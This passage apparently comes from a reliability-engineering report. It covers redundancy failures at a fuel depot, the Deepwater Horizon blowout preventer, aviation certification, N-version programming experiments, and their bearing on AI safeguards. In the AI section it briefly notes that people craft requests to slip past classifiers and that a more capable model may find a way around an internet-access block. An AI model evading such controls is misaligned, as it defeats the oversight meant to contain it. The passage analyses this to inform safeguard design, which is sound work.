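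The tank nominally had four alarms, but three depended on the gauge that the supervisors used to control the filling, so one fault could both overfill the tank and keep those alarms from sounding. In a layer-of-protection analysis, the three would receive no credit against a stuck gauge, and the switch would be the only automatic layer left. An analyst who assumed that the gauge would stick once in ten years would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about 500. With the switch disabled, preventing an overflow depended on someone noticing every time the reading froze.

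The COMAH Competent Authority criticises the managers for never considering the two weaknesses together. The unreliable gauge made the depot more dependent on the switch, which was often out of action. One supervisor had asked for a second switch because of the gauge. In 2004 the depot had used Tank 912 for about three months after staff knew its previous switch was broken, and it had run a neighbouring tank for at least nine months without a working switch.

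The walls around the tanks, the layer that should have contained any spill, failed as well because the fire destroyed the sealant in their joints. The joints had no fire-resistant seals. Fuel and firefighting foam leaked out and contaminated the groundwater.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves that sits on top of a well and can close it if oil or gas starts to force its way up. In deepwater drilling, the stack is on the sea floor. Metal-backed pipe rams and rubber rings called annular preventers seal the gap around the drillpipe. If these are not enough, the blind shear ram can cut through the pipe with two blades and seal the whole well.

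On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The cement at the bottom had not sealed the well, but staff of BP and of the rig's owner, Transocean, had misread the test results. The crew began replacing the heavy drilling mud with seawater, which is too light to hold back the oil and gas. This left the blowout preventer as the only physical barrier that could contain them. At about 9:43 p.m. the crew closed an annular preventer, which leaked. Four minutes later they closed at least one pipe ram, which sealed the well, but gas already above the blowout preventer reached the rig and exploded, killing eleven people.

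The explosion probably cut the cables and the hydraulic line to the sea floor. This should have triggered the preventer's "deadman" system, which closes the blind shear ram automatically when power, communication and hydraulic pressure from the rig are all lost. The preventer had two control pods, one blue and one yellow, with two computers in each, and any one of the four computers should have been able to carry out the sequence.

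The blue pod had failed before the emergency began. Some of its wires were missing, broken or connected wrongly, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this caused the pod to register a loss of power and communication from the rig as soon as the crew armed the deadman system. The pod then ran on battery power while it monitored the hydraulic pressure, until its main 27-volt battery was empty and it could not open any valves.

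In the yellow pod, someone had miswired the valve that controlled the shear ram. The valve had two coils, one for each computer, and either coil could open it. Because of the wiring mistake, the coils' magnetic fields cancelled each other out when both were switched on, and the valve stayed shut. But one of the computers had a failing 9-volt battery and probably did not work in the cold water that night. If this reconstruction is right, the yellow pod worked only because the battery fault left the other coil to open the valve alone.

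The ram then closed, but the drillpipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades, so they punctured it without cutting all the way through, and oil began to flow again. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks the pipe most likely buckled because the crew had successfully closed another safeguard, the pipe ram, a few minutes earlier. That trapped high pressure inside the drillpipe while the pressure around it, above the pipe ram, was falling, and this difference can bend a slightly curved pipe.

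The investigations disagree about how the preventer failed. The Board could not rule out that the pipe buckled under the weight of the equipment above it, or that the ram closed only on 22 April, when an underwater robot triggered a different emergency function. Transocean argued that the blue pod had worked on the night of the accident and that its battery ran down afterwards. The lesson about redundancy holds whichever account is right. The preventer had four computers to give the command but only one ram that could cut the pipe and seal the well, and even four working computers could not have centred the pipe.

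For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew also used drillpipe 6⅝ inches in diameter, which was too large for the blind shear ram to cut reliably, according to the manufacturer's formulas. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with a stronger ram first and then close the blind shear ram, but the deadman system could not carry out that sequence. On the day of the accident, the pipe in the preventer happened to be thin enough for the blind shear ram to cut.

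### Why the tests missed the faults

The crew tested the preventer's everyday functions weekly. These tests closed the shear ram at low pressure, which is enough when no pipe is in the way, and used a different valve from the miswired one. US rules did not require a test of the high-pressure function, and neither the rules nor industry guidance required any test of the deadman system. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator had warned that the system had practically no diagnostics, and that the first sign of a fault would be its failure to operate in an emergency.

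Transocean staff had probably rebuilt the miswired valve on the rig. The company's instructions told them to switch on both coils together afterwards, which would have exposed the mistake, whereas testing each coil separately would not. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record that anyone had tested the coils together. The first forensic examination after the accident also missed the problem. The examiners' test equipment switched on both coils when set to switch on one, and one when set to switch on both, so the results at first suggested that the valve could open with both coils on.

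US rules have required tests of the deadman system since the accident. Under the industry standard of the time, testers cut power and hydraulic pressure to the preventer and checked whether the sequence ran. One working computer out of four is enough to pass, so the test could miss the faults found on the Deepwater Horizon. The manufacturer's factory test checks each computer separately and would have caught both the blue pod's faulty wiring and the miswired valve.

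Redundancy can hide a fault from the crew if they test only the whole system. To estimate the effect, suppose that each of two pods breaks at the rate λ used above, that β is 5%, and that the crew tests the pods once a year but only together. If one pod breaks, the other still lets the test succeed, so the broken pod stays in service until the other one fails too. In the fifth year, both pods are broken on about 1 demand in 600, compared with 1 in 1,850 if the crew had tested each pod separately every year.

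The US rules on blowout preventers have changed since the Board made this criticism in 2014, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) proposes to revise the 2023 version.

### Failure rates in the field

Norway's industry guideline for blowout preventers, which the offshore regulator enforces, requires at least level 2, meaning fewer than 1 failure in 100 demands, for sealing the gap around a drillpipe and for sealing an open hole. It sets no level for cutting a pipe and sealing the well, although it mentions data suggesting that level 2 might be achievable. The blind shear ram, which does this cutting and sealing, can fail if it is too weak to cut the pipe or if a joint between two lengths of pipe, which most rams cannot cut, lies between its blades.

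An operator needs about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a function fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100. Six rigs that each close a pipe ram once a week would collect that many in a year. These tests would be good evidence that the rams close reliably in a quiet well, but closing one during a blowout is harder. The annular preventer that leaked on the Deepwater Horizon was of a kind that crews test regularly. It probably leaked because the rushing fluid wore away its rubber as it closed.

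Evidence on whether a ram can cut pipe accumulates much more slowly. Each cut can damage the ram, so operators do not test cutting regularly and rely on factory tests and the manufacturer's calculations. The Deepwater Horizon's ram cut a 6⅝-inch pipe in 2003, but a single success is compatible with almost any failure rate.

US operators must report failures of well control equipment to a confidential government programme. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023) covers the Gulf of Mexico from 2017 to 2023. In 2023 operators reported 337 failures, or 20.6 per 1,000 days of blowout preventer activity. For preventers on the sea floor the rate was about 23 per 1,000 days, down from 43 the year before. Seven of the failures in 2023 forced crews to bring sea-floor equipment to the surface, or roughly one in every 1,800 days of activity. Wear caused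 nearly half of the sea-floor failures since 2017, and errors in maintenance or procedures caused more than a fifth.

These counts of faults per day cannot be converted into probabilities of failure on demand. A leaking control valve counts as a failure even if its duplicate takes over, and the programme does not report how often the equipment failed when crews needed it. Testing does catch many faults before they matter. Of the 994 failures that operators reported for 2019, crews found 84.7% during maintenance, inspection and testing, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (2024). A fault that no test can reveal would not appear in this share. Reporting was also incomplete, at least at first. In 2017, only 18 of the 25 operators with rigs in the Gulf reported any failures, according to The Maritime Executive's *GOM* (2018).

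The Norwegian target also covers only what happens after someone presses the button. That person first has to notice a kick, which is oil or gas entering the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says that even level 1 or 2 is hard to reach once the human response is included. It cites figures from Transocean, whose rigs had 71 kicks in 2009. In six of them, fluids got past the preventer, and mud and gas escaped uncontrolled onto the rig.

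That is about 1 kick in 12, which would put the crew and the preventer together at level 1. With only six such events at one company in one year, the true rate could be from about 3% to 17%. The equipment may have worked in all six cases, with the crew closing it too late. The result for the people on the rig can be the same, as on the Deepwater Horizon, where the gas that exploded had passed the preventer before the pipe ram closed.

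## Aircraft systems and the limits of testing

Six drilling rigs can produce enough data within a year to show that their pipe rams fail on fewer than 1 demand in 100. Aircraft makers work to a far stricter target, under which each type of failure that could destroy an airliner may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing before an aircraft enters service can't come close to confirming such a rate. Adding backup systems doesn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to show that the backups almost never fail together. Much of the evidence that airliners are extremely safe comes from decades of flying similar designs. AI developers have no such record for models they replace every few months.

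### The billion-hour target

The target goes back to Concorde. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all such failures together. Checking every hazard against a single total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways of failing catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion. The tenth and the hundred were round guesses, but US regulators adopted the figure in 1982 and still use it.

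Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimated that at this failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of even one failure in 30 years of service. They did not consider the target unreasonable, because an aircraft has many systems that could fail catastrophically.

Manufacturers rely on redundancy to meet this target. They must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. A catastrophe then takes at least two failures, and if these are independent, analysts can multiply their probabilities. Suppose a backup has a dormant fault with probability 1 in 1,000, and the part it backs up fails once in a million hours. The aircraft then loses both at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the target.

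The FAA treats several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Analysts therefore look for causes that could affect more than one system, such as a fire, a fluid leak, a maintenance error or a faulty sensor that feeds several computers, but they can only check for causes that someone thinks of.

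Software is harder to fit into the calculation. Mechanical parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but a programming error is present from the start and does harm only when a particular input triggers it. For complex systems, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a set of rules on how developers specify, write and check the software. The rules become stricter as the possible harm grows. The aviation software standard gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from such work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that existing methods gave no results "in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure rate and then certified software by a method that could not show the software met it.

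### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has passed n trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

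Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, provided that the trials resemble real use and nobody changes the system during the test. This is why an operator needs 300 successful closures for a pipe ram. The rule also applies when n counts hours instead of trials. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the test has to run more than 50% longer to reach the original bound.

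The table applies the rule to the FAA's four grades of dangerous failure.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
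| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A thousand units running day and night would need 340 years to accumulate the hours in the last row. The world's airlines together fly roughly 80 million hours a year and would need almost 40 years.

Repairing faults as they appear improves a program, but it doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) used data from an experiment that repeatedly ran programs until they failed and then repaired them. One program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1% after five repairs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if it kept improving at that pace and handled one input a minute, testers would have to remove about 17 faults before it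 failed less than once in a billion hours. Finding the last of these would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times the normal speed.

Testing and fixing a program improves its reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule this out only if the repaired program runs for a long time.

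### Testing whether backups fail together

Butler and Finelli also considered whether redundancy could get around these testing times. Suppose that three teams each write their own version of a program and that the aircraft follows the majority. The system then fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. Say that each version runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. If the versions fail independently, the system fails at a rate of about

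3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

or once in 93 million hours. By the rule of three, about 35 days of failure-free testing would establish the failure rate assumed for each version. The assumption of independence would then turn a month's work into a result that would take some 32,000 years to confirm directly. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli's rough limits for the system's failure rate run from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

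The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so it fails at least as often as any pair does. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to show that every pair fails together less often than that, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

Butler and Finelli give an example of how easily a shorter test can mislead. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that a given pair would fail together once in 10 billion hours if failures were independent, but that a hidden shared fault makes versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions failed independently, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

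Several experiments have disproved independence in programs that fail often, but no feasible experiment can confirm it at the low failure rates that aircraft require. Butler and Finelli accept the assumption of independence for physical faults in computers with separate housings and power supplies, because the separation gives a physical reason for it. Programming errors come from human reasoning, and nothing comparable keeps two people from making the same mistake. A redundant program may still be as reliable as its makers hope, but they can't confirm this by testing before it goes into service.

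### What prior evidence can add

A clean test might count for more if there are other reasons to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini examined this with Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence arrives. They first considered an analyst who knows nothing about the system and treats all failure rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, this analyst should believe that

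P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000. An analyst would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before it could be given an even chance of lasting a billion more.

Someone with better prior information can reach a stronger conclusion, but it will rest mostly on that information. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

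A developer's good track record could justify some prior confidence. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten straight successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new project is like the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

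Conservative Bayesian inference asks less of the analyst, who states only the beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, apply this thinking to an expert's claim about a failure rate. For example, an expert might be 99% sure that a shutdown system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000. In the worst case, the remaining 1% belongs to a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as

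0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01

So the expert's statement doesn't support a failure probability lower than 1 in 100, because the doubt about the claim is much larger than the claimed failure rate.

A clean record makes the worst cases less likely, and this helps most if there is a real chance that the system has no relevant faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call this the "probability of perfection". They regard careful development methods as evidence for it, and not for any particular failure rate above zero. Suppose that this probability is 90%, that nothing is known about the failure rate in the other 10% of cases, and that the system has run for t₀ hours without failing. If λ is the failure rate of an imperfect system and u = e^(−λt₀), the chance of a failure in the next t₀ hours is

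0.1(u − u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

This chance is largest, at 2.6%, when u is about 0.49. An analyst with no prior knowledge would put it at 50%. Over the next 10t₀ hours, the chance is at most 7.3%, compared with 91% for the analyst with no prior knowledge.

That is a large gain, but it depends entirely on the 90%. One way to justify such a number would be to collect data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turns out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody does this. One relevant failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, at least until someone repairs the fault.

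In their 2011 article, they also correct readers who thought they had said that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000. The limit varies between systems, since a simple shutdown program is much easier to check than a national air traffic network. Faster computers have also made long simulated tests practical, although testers then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks the results.

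### Eastern Air Lines 855

On 5 May 1983, a three-engine Eastern Air Lines L-1011 with 172 people on board left Miami for the Bahamas. *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, records that the low oil pressure light for one engine came on about 19 minutes into the flight. The crew shut that engine down and turned back. A second engine stopped at 9:28 and the third five minutes later. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down. They landed safely in Miami on that engine alone.

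All three engines had lost oil and failed because of a mistake made during a routine check for engine trouble. Each engine had a magnetic plug in its oil system to catch metal particles, an early sign of damage, and mechanics regularly removed the plugs to inspect them. Before this flight, mechanics had installed the plugs without their O-rings, the seals that keep the oil in.

To see how badly the product rule can mislead here, suppose that an engine fails once in 10,000 hours. Three independent failures in the same hour would then occur once in a trillion hours. If mechanics make the same serious mistake on all three engines before just one flight in a million, and a flight lasts an hour, the shared cause is a million times more likely. (Both rates are invented for the example.)

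The NTSB found that Eastern had already had 12 cases of oil loss on engines of this type in less than two years. Crews had to shut down an engine in eight of them, and faulty installation of the same plug caused three of those shutdowns. Each time, the other engines kept the aircraft flying, so managers could easily see the incidents as proof that redundancy worked. The NTSB blamed the mechanics and supervisors for not following the procedures, and the managers for not recognising what the incidents meant.

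Staggering maintenance on an aircraft's engines removes much of the danger of making the same mistake on both. US rules for twin-engine airliners on long routes over water now limit when airlines can do the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. Airlines that must do so need extra precautions, such as using a different mechanic for each engine.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor reading set off the same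 sequence on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

The ban on catastrophic single failures should have prevented this design. But Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The pilots were therefore the only safeguard against a catastrophe if the sensor failed, and Boeing treated their response as practically certain.

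The guidance still allows manufacturers to count on pilots in this way. The FAA considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew errors. Analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly if a warning is recognisable and the necessary action does not overload them. The "major" rating allows a fault to occur at most once in 100,000 hours. If pilots failed to respond correctly to such a fault 1 time in 10, like the operator in the fuel-tank example, it would cause a crash once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the target rate for catastrophic failures. If they failed only 1 time in 1,000, the crash rate would still be ten times the target.

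The faulty sensor also made the pilots' task harder. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US safety board reported that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor fault that could cause this. In both accidents, the fault also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews had to deal with the moving stabiliser amid several misleading warnings, so good simulator results were weak evidence that they would succeed. Another alert was meant to warn crews that the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the aircraft because Boeing had mistakenly made it depend on an optional display.

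The fault had appeared on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash. The crew on that flight switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. After the crash, US regulators estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. They warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The MAX returned to service from late 2020 with software that compares both sensors. Congress also told the regulators to make manufacturers document failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them, and the 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

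### Why airliners are so safe

Accidents like these have become very rare. The International Air Transport Association's *Annual Safety Report* for 2024 counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or about one in 5.8 million. If the average flight lasts two hours, the rate is about one fatal accident in 12 million hours from all causes, including weather and pilot error. Even this total is slightly below the British limit for system failures alone. The industry as a whole therefore appears to have met the overall limit from which the billion-hour target came, but the flying record can't confirm that any particular failure on a particular type of aircraft is as rare as one in a billion hours.

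The official explanation is that careful design and certification produced this record. Downer, the critic of nuclear risk assessments, doubts that certification alone could have done so. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he accepts that nobody can establish such low failure rates by testing and calculation, and offers three other reasons for the industry's success. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them so much that even rare faults come to light, and investigators examine accidents and near misses thoroughly. The three depend on one another, because lessons from a crash apply only if the next aircraft is similar enough.

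The official account is closer to Downer's than one might expect. The FAA justifies keeping the 1960s figures on the grounds that safety in service has been acceptable. It rejects a calculated rate of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and it sometimes lets manufacturers rely on a similar system's service record instead of a full analysis.

Calculations have also been inaccurate where the technology was new. Boeing predicted that the lithium-ion batteries of its 787 would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries overheated within nine days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that many hours would have been about 1 in 75,000. MCAS was also a new function, although it was added to an old aircraft design.

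Slow change can't be the whole explanation for aircraft safety, though. The fuselages of the 787 and the Airbus A350 are largely carbon fibre, a considerable change from aluminium, and this has so far caused no fatal accidents. Redundancy and careful analysis must also have made early jets safe enough for airlines to keep flying them and learn from their faults. Downer makes a strong case that the industry knows how safe its aircraft are mainly from flying them. It is harder to establish how much of that safety comes from slow change, because accident rates can't separate its effect from those of redundancy, analysis, better pilot training and ground-collision warnings.

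### Applying these conditions to AI models

AI models that developers replace every few months do not meet the condition of stable design. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing a trusted design in small steps, leaving each version in service long enough to build up a record, and keeping the interactions between its parts simple. Successive AI models may have a similar overall structure, but training a new one makes changes throughout the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can list these changes as an aircraft engineer can list redesigned parts, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free trials starts again with each model.

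AI models come much closer on the amount of experience. Suppose a model and its safeguards receive 10,000 disallowed requests a day for four months and block every one. By the rule of three, their failure rate is below 1 in 400,000. But this estimate requires someone to notice every failure. An airliner crash is obvious, but a dangerous answer that gets past a classifier looks like any other answer unless someone checks it. Future requests must also resemble the earlier ones, and people trying to get past a safeguard look for requests unlike the ones it has already blocked.

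AI systems only partly meet the condition of thorough investigation. Developers have published detailed reports on some incidents and have let outside researchers examine a few. Aviation has permanent, independent investigators with legal powers to obtain evidence, and their findings reach manufacturers and airlines around the world. AI has no comparable system, and much still depends on what developers choose to disclose.

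Littlewood and Strigini also advise putting safety functions in separate, simple systems. An AI developer could follow this advice by keeping a safeguard unchanged while the model behind it changes. A block on internet access, for example, is ordinary software that engineers can inspect and leave alone for years. Its reliability record would carry over to a new model only if that model put no more strain on it than the old one did. A more capable model may find a way around the block that no earlier model tried.

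## Programs and AI models that check one another

Paired diesel generators rarely fail together, and fifteen years of US records contain only a few cases. Joint failures are easier to study in programs, because researchers can run them on a million inputs and count every failure. In N-version programming, the practice in Butler and Finelli's example, several people or teams write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, who proposed the method with Liming Chen in the 1970s, expected that programmers who worked separately would rarely make the same errors.

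In most experiments the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain, and AI models that write code or grade each other's answers also share many errors. In the experiments below, a majority vote among three programs still cut average failures by a factor of about 1.2 to 64, but nobody has found a reliable way to predict this factor for a new system.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

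*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether programs written separately fail independently of one another. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads a set of radar points and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The program checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. It produces 241 yes-or-no values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

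The students tested their own programs. Each program then had to pass 200 more test cases, which differed from program to program so that this step would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases, meant to represent a lifetime of use. Six programs never failed. The average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program's was almost 1%.

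Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. To find out how many to expect under independence, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. Programs i and j would then fail together at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Adding this up over all 351 pairs gives

½[(Σpᵢ)² − Σpᵢ²]

The 27 published rates add up to 0.01896 and their squares to 0.0001042, which gives 0.0001276, or about 128 cases in a million. That figure counts a case three times if three programs fail on it, and correcting for this gives about 127.

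The expected count of 127 has a standard deviation of roughly its square root, 11.3, so the observed count of 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson calculated this statistic, called z, as 100.5, and a value of about 2.6 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. A large z doesn't by itself mean strong dependence, because z grows with the number of test cases. The ratio of observed to expected cases, about ten here, is more informative. The gap was much wider for larger groups of programs. At least three programs failed together on 704 cases, while independence predicts fewer than one.

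One of the shared faults arose in comparing angles. The specification required programmers to compare numbers with a routine that treats them as equal if they are very close. Several programmers used it on the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0.1° and 0.2° differ by less than 0.00001, so the routine can treat two different angles as equal.

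Other programs failed together even though their faults looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the code. The programmers' backgrounds did not explain the pattern either. Every group of correlated failures involved programs from both universities, and one participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student with no such experience.

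### The critics' objections

Avizienis and three of his former students rejected the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded about five years after the first paper with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections at length. The critics said that students had written poor programs for a class without a disciplined method, that 200 test cases were far too few, and that the task was too small for the programs to differ much. One critic argued that voting produces a wrong result only if most of the programs give the same wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every case in which most of the programs failed, whether or not their answers matched.

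Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed much less often than those from Avizienis's own experiments at UCLA, judging by the failure rates UCLA had published. They said the 200 test cases were an entry check for the experiment and did not replace the students' own testing. Their programs averaged 554 lines and the Pascal program from UCLA's latest experiment had 1,288, so both were small by industrial standards. On voting, they pointed out that a flight computer that gives no answer has also failed. That argument is convincing for an aircraft in flight, but less so for a system that can safely stop when its programs disagree.

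The critics also said their own results differed from Knight and Leveson's. In the latest UCLA experiment, programmers removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that this count does not measure how often the programs failed on the same input. UCLA's specification also left the programmers less room to differ, because it was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms.

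Knight and Leveson could also cite an experiment that NASA sponsored in 1985, which Eckhardt, Knight and others describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Sixty programmers from four universities wrote 20 versions of a program that calculates an aircraft's acceleration from partly broken sensors. The researchers again found that the versions did not fail independently. One of Avizienis's former students took part in the experiment.

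Later evidence gives the critics some support. In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote the same program from a corrected specification. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu (one of the original critics) and Vouk report that 30 of the finished programs never failed when run on 100,000 random cases. Among the other four, one pair failed together on 25 cases and another pair on 32. Given how often each of the four failed, about 63 joint failures would be expected if the programs had failed independently, slightly more than the 57 that occurred.

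All 57 involved one badly written program, so this is weak evidence for independence. The result does suggest that thorough testing can remove many shared faults. Before the programs passed an acceptance test of about 1,200 cases, 13 of the 34 teams had made the same mistake in setting a display mode. Four teams had forgotten to cut sensor readings to 12 bits, as had 11 of the 20 American teams 17 years earlier. The omission recurred even though the two groups worked in different countries and programming languages.

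### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who share no teachers or ideas can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. They imagined all the programmers who might have written a given program and defined θ(x) as the share of their programs that fail on input x. If a tenth of the programs fail on an input, for example, its θ is 0.1.

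A program chosen at random fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use. Now choose another program at random, without regard to the first. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of one program has no influence on the choice of the other. Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

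where the last step is the definition of variance. The term E[θ]² is what the product rule predicts. Since a variance cannot be negative, two programs fail together on average at least as often as the product rule implies, and they match it only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 99% of inputs are easy and never cause a failure, while each of the remaining 1% causes a tenth of all programs to fail. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the product rule predicts that two programs will fail together once in a million inputs. The real rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, 100 times higher. If one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. The same happens when a classifier checks only the disguised requests that got past a model's refusals.

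Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example. About 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. In their model, it takes 17 programs to reach that level.

Majority voting can make failure more likely. If 60% of all programs fail on some input, a majority of three randomly chosen programs fails on it with probability 0.648, and this probability approaches 1 as more programs vote. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which reliability peaked at seven programs and fell when more were added.

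These results are averages over all the programs that might have been written, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. A low failure rate doesn't show that programs fail independently, because independence depends on how much θ varies across inputs. The programs in the example work 99.9% of the time, but their failures are strongly dependent.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered programmers whom a manager deliberately makes work in different ways, for instance with different algorithms. Each method A and B then has its own difficulty function, and

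P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended this to redundant systems in general.

In the example, each method could have its own set of hard inputs, making up 1% of all inputs. If the two sets are the same, the joint failure rate is 1 in 10,000, as before. If half of the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B, it is 1 in 20,000. Using different methods is therefore likely to reduce joint failures, but the pair does better than independent programs only if this overlap is below 1%. Developers cannot calculate the covariance in advance, because they don't know which inputs are hard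 until programs fail on them.

### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision, make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five such tools running 23 models. Each combination of tool and model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case entry test, and most of the others had not produced a usable program.

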